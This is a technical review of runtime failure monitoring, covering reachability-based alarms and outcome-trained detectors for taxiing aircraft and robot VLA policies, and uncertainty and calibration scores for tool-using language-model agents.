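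The time limit determines whether an alarm is useful. The 10-step tube starts at a deviation of 1.15, which is too late for a backup controller that pushes the car back by at most 0.05 per step and can recover only from deviations below 1. The 50-step tube includes the centre of the lane, so its monitor would raise an alarm at the start of every run. With the 20-step tube, a car that starts at the centre triggers the alarm at step 30, six steps before the last point at which the backup controller can recover.

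Engineers don't need to simulate a whole run from every state, because they can work backwards from the time limit. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the failure set, counted as negative inside it, and let V(x, t) be the smallest distance that the system will reach between time t and the time limit. In discrete time,

V(x, T) = l(x)

V(x, t) = min[l(x), V(x′, t + 1)]

where x′ is the state that follows x. The tube consists of the states for which V(x, 0) is zero or less. Each state requires only one step of simulation, because the calculation has already given the value of the next state.

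### Labels for 240,000 runway images

Gupta and colleagues used this method on the taxiing aircraft. They tested all 12 combinations of three runways, two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and two kinds of sky (clear and overcast). For each one, they computed a tube with a time limit of 8 seconds from the network's responses on a grid of about a million states, as Chakraborty and Bansal had done. At 5 metres per second the aircraft covers 40 metres in that time, so "safe" means safe for the next 40 metres.

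They then picked 20,000 random states for each combination, rendered the images and labelled each one by whether its state lay inside the tube. This produced 240,000 labelled images without human annotators. They trained an ordinary image classifier to predict the labels. In use, the classifier receives only the current image, not the aircraft's position or the tube.

The tests took place at 5 pm, a time of day that was not in the training data, and two of the five airports were also new. Recall is the share of dangerous images that the classifier caught, and the two figures in each cell are for clear and overcast skies:

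| Airport | In the training data | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | yes | 91.5%, 92.2% | 95.9%, 97.0% |
| Atlanta | yes | 97.4%, 95.9% | 98.2%, 98.0% |
| Eielson | yes | 93.2%, 93.7% | 97.7%, 98.0% |
| Newark | no | 96.3%, 94.2% | 96.3%, 96.7% |
| San Francisco | no | 90.3%, 90.6% | 89.7%, 90.6% |

The flagged images included views close to the runway's edge and views of painted markings that the taxiing network mistook for the centreline. The classifier flagged one such view by day but not by night, when lights along the centreline help the network locate the aircraft.

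The maps of the aircraft's states showed that neither estimation error nor the five-network ensemble picks out the same states as the tube. Gupta and colleagues give no recall figures for either, so the size of the classifier's advantage is unknown. However, they also trained a classifier on labels based on estimation error, and it showed the same mismatch with the tube. Both classifiers take one image at a time as input, as most OOD detectors do, so the difference between them came from the labels.

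### A limit on missed dangers

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid calculation with a single neural network that approximates V across several times of day and weather conditions. Computing a tube this way took about 15 hours, mostly for rendering images and running the taxiing network. They estimate that simulating a million runs would take about 70 days. A classifier trained on the new labels had a recall of 95.3% to 99.7% in the evening tests.

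They also compared the tube with a method that flags an input if its gradient with respect to the network's weights points in a direction unlike those from training. This method matched the tube better than estimation error or the ensemble did, but it still misclassified many states, especially in the left half of the map.

Examples of failure also make a new kind of guarantee possible. The conformal bands in FIPER and similar monitors limit false alarms, because engineers calibrate them on successful runs. Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated their threshold only on dangerous images, which limits the share of dangers that the monitor misses:

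1. Give each dangerous calibration image the score 1 − p, where p is the classifier's estimated probability of danger.
2. Choose q by the split conformal rule, so that a new dangerous image has a score of at most q with the desired probability.
3. Raise an alarm whenever p is at least 1 − q.

For a target recall of 99.5%, q was 0.981, so the monitor raised an alarm whenever the estimated probability of danger reached 1.9%. Average recall over the five airports rose from 98.0% to 99.2%, and average accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8%. Recall fell short of the target because the calibration images included no evening scenes and no images from the two new airports, so they were not exchangeable with the test images.

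Recalibrating with images from the test conditions brought average recall to 99.5%, but accuracy dropped to 87.3%. At San Francisco in clear weather, accuracy was 67.0%, and nearly all the errors were false alarms. The guarantee applies to single images drawn at random, not to the whole sequence of images in a run.

### Working backwards without a simulator

One image of the runway shows almost everything that matters about the aircraft's state. A robot arm handling loose objects has many more state variables, and its engineers often know only whether each recorded run succeeded. They can still use that outcome to train a monitor on the earlier steps of the run.

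Francis-Meretzki and colleagues do this with temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Let f(hₜ) be the monitor's estimate of the chance of success given the history hₜ up to step t. In its basic form, the method trains each estimate towards the next one, f(hₜ₊₁), and the last estimate towards the outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. The outcome therefore spreads backwards from step to step, much as V does in the calculation of a tube.

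Suppose ten recorded runs reach a point where the gripper holds a cup above a box, and eight of them succeed. Only one of the ten started with the cup on its side, and that run failed. A monitor fitted directly to outcomes would estimate a 0% chance of success from such a start. A monitor trained with temporal-difference learning would estimate 80%, provided it treats all ten runs alike once the cup is above the box. Temporal-difference learning makes better use of scarce data, but 80% would be too high if cups that start on their sides tend to slip out of the gripper later.

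In tests with simulated and real robots, the method improved on earlier ways of calibrating a VLA's confidence.

### One monitor for many tasks

Engineers often train a separate failure detector for each task, which is impractical for a VLA that can receive any written instruction. *SAFE* (2025) trains one detector on several tasks and tests it on others. The detector's input is the features from the VLA's last layer, which the VLA computes anyway, so it adds less than a millisecond per decision. By comparison, sampling ten plans instead of one made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

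SAFE comes in two versions. One is a small network g that scores each step separately and adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here eₜ stands for the features at step t, and σ maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the scores up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one. The other version is recurrent, so it carries a memory of earlier steps. Both versions need only one label per run and use conformal bands to set the alarm threshold.

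The simulated tests covered four combinations of VLA and task set, with some tasks held out. These are average AUROCs:

| Score | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| RND | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| FAIL-Detect's flow score | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Variance of sampled plans | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| SAFE, summed | 0.814 | 0.780 |
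| SAFE, recurrent | 0.823 | 0.770 |

The first four methods are familiar OOD detectors that the researchers adapted to use failed runs as well. The nearest-neighbour score, for instance, is the distance to features from successful runs minus the distance to features from failed ones. Given the same outcome labels as SAFE, this method came within 0.01 of it on tasks seen in training. SAFE's advantage was mostly on new tasks, where the distances transferred less well.

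SAFE's summed score can only rise during a run, like the clock that Li, Fan and colleagues tested, so part of its success may come from the length of failed runs. The main comparison in *SAFE* doesn't include such a clock. In the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper, so the monitor detected failures that were already under way.

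### Which steps of a failed run were at fault

Labelling every step of a failed run as a failure is crude. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, most of the steps marked as failures show good behaviour. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* keeps the single label per run but uses it differently. Its monitor outputs a score between 0 and 1 at each step, and training minimises two losses:

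- between runs: max(0, m₁ − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)
- within a failed run: max(0, m₂ − average score after the onset + average score before it)

The onset is the step at which the score rises most sharply, so nobody has to label the step that went wrong. m₁ sets how large the gap should be between the peak scores of failed and successful runs, and m₂ does the same for the average scores before and after the onset. Suppose a failed run has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, and the highest score in a successful run is 0.3. With m₁ = 1, the first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training pushes the two peaks further apart. The onset is step 4. The average score is 0.13 before that step and 0.75 from it onward, a gap larger than m₂ = 0.5, so the second loss is already zero.

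These are balanced accuracies on new tasks, with SAFE's summed version for comparison:

| Policy and tasks | Nearest neighbours | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 0.639 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π₀, simulated household tasks | 0.623 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.704 | 0.641 | 0.713 |
| π0.5, real robot with cubes | 0.658 | 0.797 | 0.914 |
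| π0.5, real robot in a kitchen | 0.644 | 0.878 | 0.972 |

The new method consistently beat SAFE, but on VLABench it barely beat nearest neighbours. The results are averages over thresholds that allow false alarms in 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs, which would often interrupt a working robot.

When the researchers replaced the recurrent monitor with one that scored each step separately, with no memory of earlier steps, balanced accuracy fell from 0.843 to 0.765 for OpenVLA and from 0.888 to 0.743 for π₀. A VLA's features at a single step may not show whether the robot is trying a grasp for the first time or the fifth.

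*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) gets better labels by having people watch recorded runs and mark the step at which the robot stops making progress and, if it recovers, the step at which it does so. To reduce the work, the method first trains the monitor on automatic signals, such as disagreement between successive plans and the size of the planned movements. People then label only the runs where this monitor is most uncertain, about 15% of the total.

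The table gives AUROCs on new tasks for the better of two versions of FailureSpot and for the best competing method in each column:

| Policy | Whole runs: FailureSpot | Whole runs: best other | Single steps: FailureSpot | Single steps: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 0.818 | 0.695 | 0.905 | 0.766 |
| π₀-FAST | 0.826 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.839 |
| OpenVLA | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.665 | 0.677 |

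The method helped π₀ a great deal but didn't help OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so successive plans don't overlap and the monitor can't compare them properly.

The automatic signals could also be misleading. On new tasks, a monitor trained on them alone had a single-step AUROC of 0.307 or 0.420 for π₀, depending on the version, and both are worse than guessing. π₀ often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans agree with one another even as it fails. Human labels corrected this because a person can see that the repeated attempts are failing.

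SAFE did worse in this study than in its original tests. On new tasks with OpenVLA, its summed version had an AUROC of 0.545, compared with 0.735 originally. SAFE was first trained on seven of the ten household tasks, whereas Ma and colleagues trained it on three and tested it on the other seven. Other details differed too, but the drop suggests that a monitor needs training on failures from many tasks before it works on new ones.

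### Changed scenes and reworded instructions

New conditions can degrade a monitor's performance as much as new tasks can. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare SAFE for new conditions. They add distracting objects to the scene, reword the instruction, or do both, then run the VLA again and include the new runs in the monitor's training and calibration data. In one rewording, "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" becomes "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl".

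They measured results with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. The scores are averages over nine threshold settings:

| Method | π₀, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π₀, real robot | π₀-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |
| SAFE | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| SAFECAST | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |

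The changed runs helped in all four settings. But with π₀ on the real robot, both monitors scored well below a rule that raises an alarm on every run. That rule does well on F1 because 58% of those test runs failed, while the monitors' averages include strict thresholds at which they miss many failures. Even so, an F1 of 0.541 is little reason to rely on the monitor. The paper also reports what it calls ROC-AUC, but this figure is not comparable with the AUROCs of other studies because it comes from the same nine threshold settings and constant alarms score 0 instead of 0.5.

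Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, show that a strong result can still be far from a usable monitor. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate on five simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the activity of one inner layer to recognise the last steps before a failure.

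Within failed runs, the probe ranked the 15 steps before the failure above earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Ranking steps by how much OpenVLA's actions disagreed under small changes to the image gave an AUROC of only 0.496. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC was 0.689.

The 0.972 does not measure prediction on new runs, because the runs used for fitting and testing shared the same tasks, starting states and random seed. The probe may have recognised familiar situations. The comparison was within failed runs, so a feature that tracks progress through the task could also have helped. Automatic rules set the time of each failure, for example when the robot had made too little progress for 25 steps, and nobody checked these times by hand.

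With a threshold taken from runs with unaltered images, the probe still raised 3.32 separate alarms per run on those same runs. Some may have been justified, because OpenVLA also fails often when the image is unaltered. The alarms were active for only 2.6% of the steps, but a supervisor who has to respond to three alarms in every run will soon ignore them.

### What an alarm sets off

An alarm prevents a failure only if the system responds to it in a useful way. In the taxiing study by Gupta and colleagues, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image, while the network kept steering. For one runway and set of conditions, the tube shrank from 25.75% of the states to 18.24%. Chakraborty and colleagues reduced it to 14.83% with the later classifier.

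More than half of the dangerous states therefore remained dangerous. One reason may be that the fallback stops the aircraft slowly. At 25 images per second, the rate the researchers reached with the monitor running, the aircraft needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. The time limit could also make the result look better than it is, because a slower aircraft may leave the runway just after the limit instead of just before it. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a fallback that steers by satellite positioning whenever the monitor raises an alarm. This also reduced the tube substantially, but it requires a second source of position and heading.

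Some fallbacks create new dangers. A delivery drone that lands as soon as its vision fails may come down in a tree or on a road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this problem by designing the controller and the detector together. The method starts with a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe without its perception network. For the drone, these could be the states in which it is stationary on the ground in a suitable field.

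The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each time, it computes one plan for the task and one for reaching the recovery set using only the remaining reliable sensors. It takes no action that would make the second plan impossible. The drone may therefore have to take a longer route to stay close to places where it can land.

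The controller and the detector use the same error bound. If x is the true state and x̂ is the perception network's estimate, the controller plans for every error x − x̂ inside the bound. Engineers calibrate the detector to raise an alarm when the error falls outside the bound, and the robot then switches to the fallback plan.

In the lane example, the backup controller can recover from deviations below 1. If the bound on the network's estimation error is 0.1, the main controller has to keep the estimated deviation below 0.9, ignoring how far the car moves in a single step. With a bound of 0.3, the limit drops to 0.7. A wider bound makes the car more cautious in normal driving but triggers the fallback less often.

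The calibration uses some runs in the new conditions, with known perception errors, and a version of conformal prediction that covers all the detector's decisions within a run. The safety guarantee holds even if the OOD score is poor, but a poor score leads to more unnecessary fallbacks. In one simulation without this protection, a perception network trained on clear mornings guided a taxiing aircraft successfully until rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft then ran off the runway in all 20 runs. With this protection, Sinha and colleagues kept the aircraft safe with few false alarms. Calibration needed orders of magnitude fewer examples than training the perception network.

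This approach makes single-input scores more useful than the closed-loop argument might suggest. Estimation error predicted failure poorly for the taxiing aircraft. But when engineers design the controller around an error bound, every error within the bound is harmless, so the detector only has to notice when an error exceeds it and doesn't have to predict how the run will end.

### The price of outcome labels

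Outcome labels take a lot of work to collect on real robots. For its real-robot tests, SAFE used 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, or 780 runs in total. Engineers cannot collect dozens of failures that break objects or injure people. Step-by-step labels require further human work. For FailureSpot, researchers inspected 500 runs for each of three policies frame by frame, mostly to test the method.

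Simulators make failures easy to generate, but only where engineers can model both the machine and what its camera records. The grid method also becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 101 values for each of three variables, the taxiing grid had about a million states, and with six variables it would have about a trillion. Neural approximations of V ease this problem but still need simulated images from across the state space. Neither taxiing monitor was tested on a real runway.

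Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a monitor entirely on simulated runs and calibrated it on a small set of real ones. It detected failures better than a monitor trained and calibrated on those real runs alone.

The monitor is also a neural network with its own training data, so a new shift can make it fail along with the policy. In the taxiing tests, one runway had yellow lines, which caused errors in the steering network. The monitor's training data included no runways with yellow lines, and the monitor often failed to detect the danger.

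## Uncertainty over the runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and reading the results. Like a robot, it acts in a closed loop, because everything it writes stays in its context (the text the model reads before each step) and its tool calls can change the outside world. If an agent books the wrong flight, its later steps start from a context that records the booking and a database with one fewer seat.

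Oh and colleagues describe one turn of this loop as follows:

- action: Aᵢ, drawn from a distribution that depends on Eᵢ₋₁ and Oᵢ₋₁
- new state: Eᵢ = h(Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ)
- observation: Oᵢ, drawn from a distribution that depends on Aᵢ and Eᵢ

An action is a tool call or a message, and an observation is a tool's result or the user's reply. The state E contains the conversation log, which the agent can read in full, and the database, which it can see only through its tools. The function h adds to the log and updates the database.

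Oh and colleagues define trajectory uncertainty as the joint uncertainty of everything in the run. If U is entropy or negative log probability, it splits into a sum:

U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

where E₀ is the task and O₀ the user's opening request. They want successful runs to have lower uncertainty on average than failed ones. The formula does not guarantee this, because an agent with several equally good next steps also has high uncertainty.

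Most existing methods keep only the action terms. The observation terms are hard to estimate because they depend on people and software outside the model. Oh and colleagues had an agent's model assign probabilities to a simulated user's messages, and these differed markedly from the probabilities given by the model that had played the user.

### Combining step scores

Engineers usually compute a confidence for each step and combine the results into one number. Multiplying the confidences is equivalent to adding up their negative logarithms, as in the sum above. Other rules take the mean, the minimum or the last value. The choice can change which run looks safest:

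| Confidence at each step | Product | Mean | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: 0.95, 0.40, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Run B: 0.75 at each of 4 steps | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Run C: 0.90 at each of 12 steps | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The four rules rank the three runs in four different orders. The product penalises run C for its length, the minimum penalises run A for one doubtful step, and the last value excludes that step.

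SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), a 2025 method, gives more weight to steps that matter more in the current situation. If uₜ is the uncertainty of step t and wₜ its weight, the score for a run of T steps is

U = √[(1/T) Σₜ (wₜuₜ)²]

The weights can depend on how far the run has drifted from the original task and how poorly an action's result matches the action. Squaring gives the largest weighted uncertainties the most influence.

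### Token probabilities on tool-use tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whether scores designed for single answers can predict the success of whole runs. They used five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to the stronger MiniMax-M3. The tasks came from the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4, a benchmark for calling software functions, and from the airline, retail and telecom sets of τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer. For each task, they recorded one run in which the model always chose the most probable token, and used AUROC to measure how well each score separated successful runs from failed ones.

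Three ways of scoring each action's tokens, four ways of combining the turns (taking the first, mean, minimum or last score) and 20 pairings of model and task set gave 240 results. In 91 of them, AUROC was below 0.5, so failed runs tended to look more confident than successful ones. Many of these 91 results could be due to chance, but in 21 of them the whole 95% interval lay below 0.5.

The table shows how much the aggregation rule mattered when the score for each turn was the probability of its whole action:

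| Model and tasks | First | Mean | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, telecom | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| gpt-4o-mini, telecom | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| gpt-4o-mini, retail | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, switching from the mean to the first turn lowered AUROC from 0.725 to 0.228, but for gpt-4o-mini on the same tasks, the first turn worked better than the mean. An engineer therefore can't rely on always using the mean or on reversing the score, and has to test the rule on labelled runs of the same agent.

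More elaborate weighting did not help here. Bouchard and Chauhan adapted SAUP to their data, and their best version averaged an AUROC of 0.434 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.53 for the best fixed combination of score and simple rule. The adaptation lacked the labels that SAUP uses to learn its weights, so this is not a test of the original method.

The number of turns was sometimes more informative. Successful telecom runs by Qwen3.5-9B averaged 17.2 turns and failed ones 25.4, and ranking runs by length alone, shortest first, gave an AUROC of 0.81. However, the final number of turns is known only when the run ends.

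### Self-assessment and repeated runs

Bouchard and Chauhan also asked each model whether its own run had succeeded, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as the score. The score's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models on BFCL-v4, but ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks.

A third approach was to run the agent three more times on the same task, with some randomness, and measure how much the runs agreed. One score divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either run. For example, if one run searches, cancels and sends a message, and another only searches and sends a message, they share two of three action types, so the score is 2/3. Another score uses a second language model to decide whether two runs reached the same outcome.

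The table averages the best AUROC that each approach achieved for each pairing of model and tasks. The figures are optimistic because they select the best variant after the fact:

| Score based on | Extra work for each task | Average of best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | one model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between final messages | three runs and a small comparison model | 0.603 |
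| Agreement between actions | three runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between outcomes | three runs and three model calls | 0.686 |

Self-assessment came close to the best repeated-run scores with much less compute. Repeated runs had a clearer advantage on some airline tasks, where the outcome comparison reached 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B.

To test whether whole runs had to be resampled, Bouchard and Chauhan resampled only the next action at 647 points in gpt-4o-mini's airline runs. The best AUROC was 0.588, while having the second model compare the outcomes of whole runs gave 0.647. A single next action cannot show whether the agent will later recover. But the evidence that whole runs work better is weak, since there were only 50 tasks and 12 successes, and the other whole-run scores reached at most 0.56 for gpt-4o-mini.

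An agent's runs can also agree because it keeps failing in the same way, like the robot that repeats an unsuccessful grasp. Across τ²-bench, the second model judged 95% of pairs of successful runs equivalent, compared with 40% of pairs of failed runs and 22% of pairs with one success and one failure. On the 50 airline tasks, Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts at 31, and the score based on sets of actions had an AUROC of only 0.22.

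### Confidence at checkpoints

All these scores are computed on finished runs, but a monitor needs an estimate while the agent is still working. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for their confidence in the current action and for the chance that the whole task would succeed. Their measure, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, treats each step as a checkpoint and applies the usual expected calibration error to the stated chance of success and the run's final outcome.

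On 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles, Qwen2.5-32B's stated probabilities were off by an average of 12.5 percentage points. They were 16.6 points too low at step 1 and 32.0 points too high by step 6.

Pooling early and late checkpoints can hide such a shift. Suppose an agent states a 70% chance of success at 100 early checkpoints and 50 late ones, and 80 of the early checkpoints and 25 of the late ones belong to successful runs. Overall, 105 of the 150 checkpoints, or 70%, belong to successful runs. The agent looks perfectly calibrated, although it is 10 points too pessimistic early on and 20 points too optimistic later.

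Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger commercial model. They also tested two smaller models on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent can take up to 50 steps to complete a task. These are the average gaps between stated and actual success, in percentage points, with positive numbers for overconfidence:

| Model and tasks | Early steps | Late steps |
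|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, when a warning would be most useful, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 checkpoints. Recalibrating Qwen2.5-32B on all checkpoints together reduced the pooled error to 2.8 points but barely changed the late errors.

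On ALFWorld, by contrast, the agents were underconfident in their individual actions throughout. An engineer therefore can't tell from an agent's confidence in each step how well calibrated its forecast for the whole run is.

Stated confidence also did not reliably beat a baseline that knows only how many steps the agent has taken. These are AUROCs over all checkpoints:

| Model and tasks | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Number of steps so far |
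|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, stated confidence did slightly better than the step count, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For Gemini, stated confidence ranked runs better than the step count did, but its probabilities were much less accurate. On ALFWorld, the step count did clearly better, because successful runs tend to end early and those still going near the limit mostly fail. But like the clock that Li, Fan and colleagues tested on robots, the step count is the same for any two agents at step 20, so a supervisor can't use it to decide which one needs help.

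### How errors depend on earlier errors

ALFWorld also makes it possible to directly measure how much errors at different steps depend on one another. Its built-in planner can compute how many steps remain from any state, so Lin and colleagues could label each action by whether it moved the agent closer to the goal.

They computed the correlation between success at one step and success at every step before it. To avoid confusing error propagation with task difficulty, they compared repeated attempts at the same game. When only progress towards the goal counted as success, the correlation was 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B. When any action that did not increase the distance to the goal counted as success, the correlations were only 0.04 and 0.02.

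Even the weak dependence mattered over many steps. Under the lenient label for Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the steps' success rates predicted that 49% of runs would get through 20 steps without an error, but 62% did. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

Errors depended on each other much less when later steps did not need earlier results. Lin and colleagues also gave a model chains of four unrelated questions, either in one context or in separate ones. The correlation between errors was close to zero in three of four conditions. In the fourth, which used mathematics problems in a shared context, the correlation was 0.09, and the interval barely excluded zero.

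A correlation between errors does not show that reading an earlier mistake causes the next one, because an agent may also fail repeatedly when its first error leaves it in a difficult state. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how models carry out long tasks, examined the effect of context more directly and found that a model's own past errors in its context raise its later error rate.

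### Following uncertainty between related steps

An early mistake most affects the steps that use its result, which may come much later. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a run as a graph. Its method, RUPA, links each step to earlier steps it follows, repeats, continues or responds to. RUPA measures the uncertainty of the agent's own steps by entropy, and that of tool results by signs such as error messages and empty responses.

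The uncertainty that a step t inherits from earlier steps i is roughly a weighted average of their uncertainties, with weights

wᵢₜ = ρ · r · δ^(age − 1)

Here r is the strength of the type of link, ρ measures how reliable that type is, δ is 0.8, and age is the number of steps between the two linked steps. Suppose an agent repeats a tool call that failed three steps ago with an uncertainty of 0.9, and the step just before the repeat had an uncertainty of 0.1. RUPA sets r to 0.95 for a repetition and 0.35 for following the previous step. If ρ is equal for both, the inherited uncertainty is 0.61, compared with 0.41 if the weights depended only on age. RUPA also adds a term for the agent's drift from its original goal, mixes in a running average of past uncertainty, and adds the current step's own uncertainty.

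Ma and colleagues tested RUPA with six models on τ²-bench, command-line tasks and general research questions. RUPA had the highest average AUROC for every model, from 0.577 to 0.861, but its lead over the next-best method was only 0.010 to 0.048. UProp, which estimates how uncertainty passes from one decision to the next, beat RUPA on τ²-bench for two models. SAUP had a higher average AUROC than plain entropy for all six models.

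Replacing the graph with a random one lowered average AUROC for MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.718 to 0.681, so the links did contribute something. RUPA also did better than the other methods when given only the start of a run. However, the comparison did not include a step count, and repetition is common in long, failing runs.

The scores were also useful for choosing actions. Qwen3.5-27B solved 21.3% of the command-line tasks when it sampled several possible actions at each step and took the one with the lowest RUPA score, compared with 10.5% when it chose among them at random.

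### Finding the steps that caused a failure

After an agent fails, a developer wants to know which steps to fix. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as contributing to the failure if it was wrong given what the agent knew, the agent did not correct it later, and it helped to cause the failure. A failed search followed by a successful retry does not count. Several steps in a run can meet this definition, since correcting only one of them might not have prevented the failure.

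Their method, OAT, needs no labelled failures. Like many robot monitors, it learns from successful runs:

1. Represent each step by the language model's internal activity.
2. Train a small network to reconstruct how this activity develops over successful runs.
3. Apply the network to a failed run and measure the reconstruction error at each step.
4. Flag the steps with the largest errors, or those above a conformal threshold set on other successful runs.

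Yeh and colleagues report that OAT, trained on only 100 successful runs, beat methods that prompt large language models to find the errors. Its F1 score was 20% higher on familiar kinds of task and 7% higher on others, and it ran 200 to 5,000 times faster. However, an unusual step is not necessarily a wrong one. OAT also starts from a run that has already failed, so these results do not measure early warning.

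### Retries and irreversible actions

A robot that drops a glass cannot undo the damage, but a software agent can often repeat a failed search or restore a file. A method that treats the first error as final will underestimate such an agent. Lin and colleagues describe an alternative that models the run as moves between states. If Q contains the chances of moving between unfinished states and b the chances of moving from each one straight to success, the eventual chances of success are

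r = (I − Q)⁻¹ b

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an agent that is on track finishes successfully with a chance of 10% at each step, makes an error with a chance of 10%, and otherwise stays on track. If every error is final, it succeeds in 50% of runs. Now suppose that after an error it has a 50% chance per step of getting back on track, a 10% chance of failing for good and a 40% chance of remaining in error. Its chance of success from the start rises to 86%.

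This calculation puts no limit on the number of steps. On ALFWorld, agents often repaired their first error but then ran out of steps. The planner's remaining route returned to its earlier length in about 60% of runs with an error, yet only 10% of these runs succeeded for Qwen3.5-9B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing the error, though harder games may also produce both more errors and more failures. The first error typically came a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. Both models' stated confidence in the faulty action averaged about 85%.

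Some software actions cannot be undone at all. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. To decide whether to step in, they compare the expected value of intervening with that of letting the agent continue:

advantage = E[value | intervene] − E[value | continue]

Suppose that asking the user incurs a loss of 0.1 and always prevents the mistake, and that the agent has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong file or recipient. If opening the wrong file incurs a loss of 0.05, the expected loss from continuing is 0.015, so the advantage of asking is −0.085. If misdirecting an email incurs a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.3 and the advantage is +0.2. The agent should therefore ask before sending the email but not before opening the file, even though its uncertainty score is the same in both cases.

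Repeating an agent's runs to measure uncertainty is also less practical when its actions are irreversible. Three extra runs are harmless in a simulator, but on a live system they could send three more emails.
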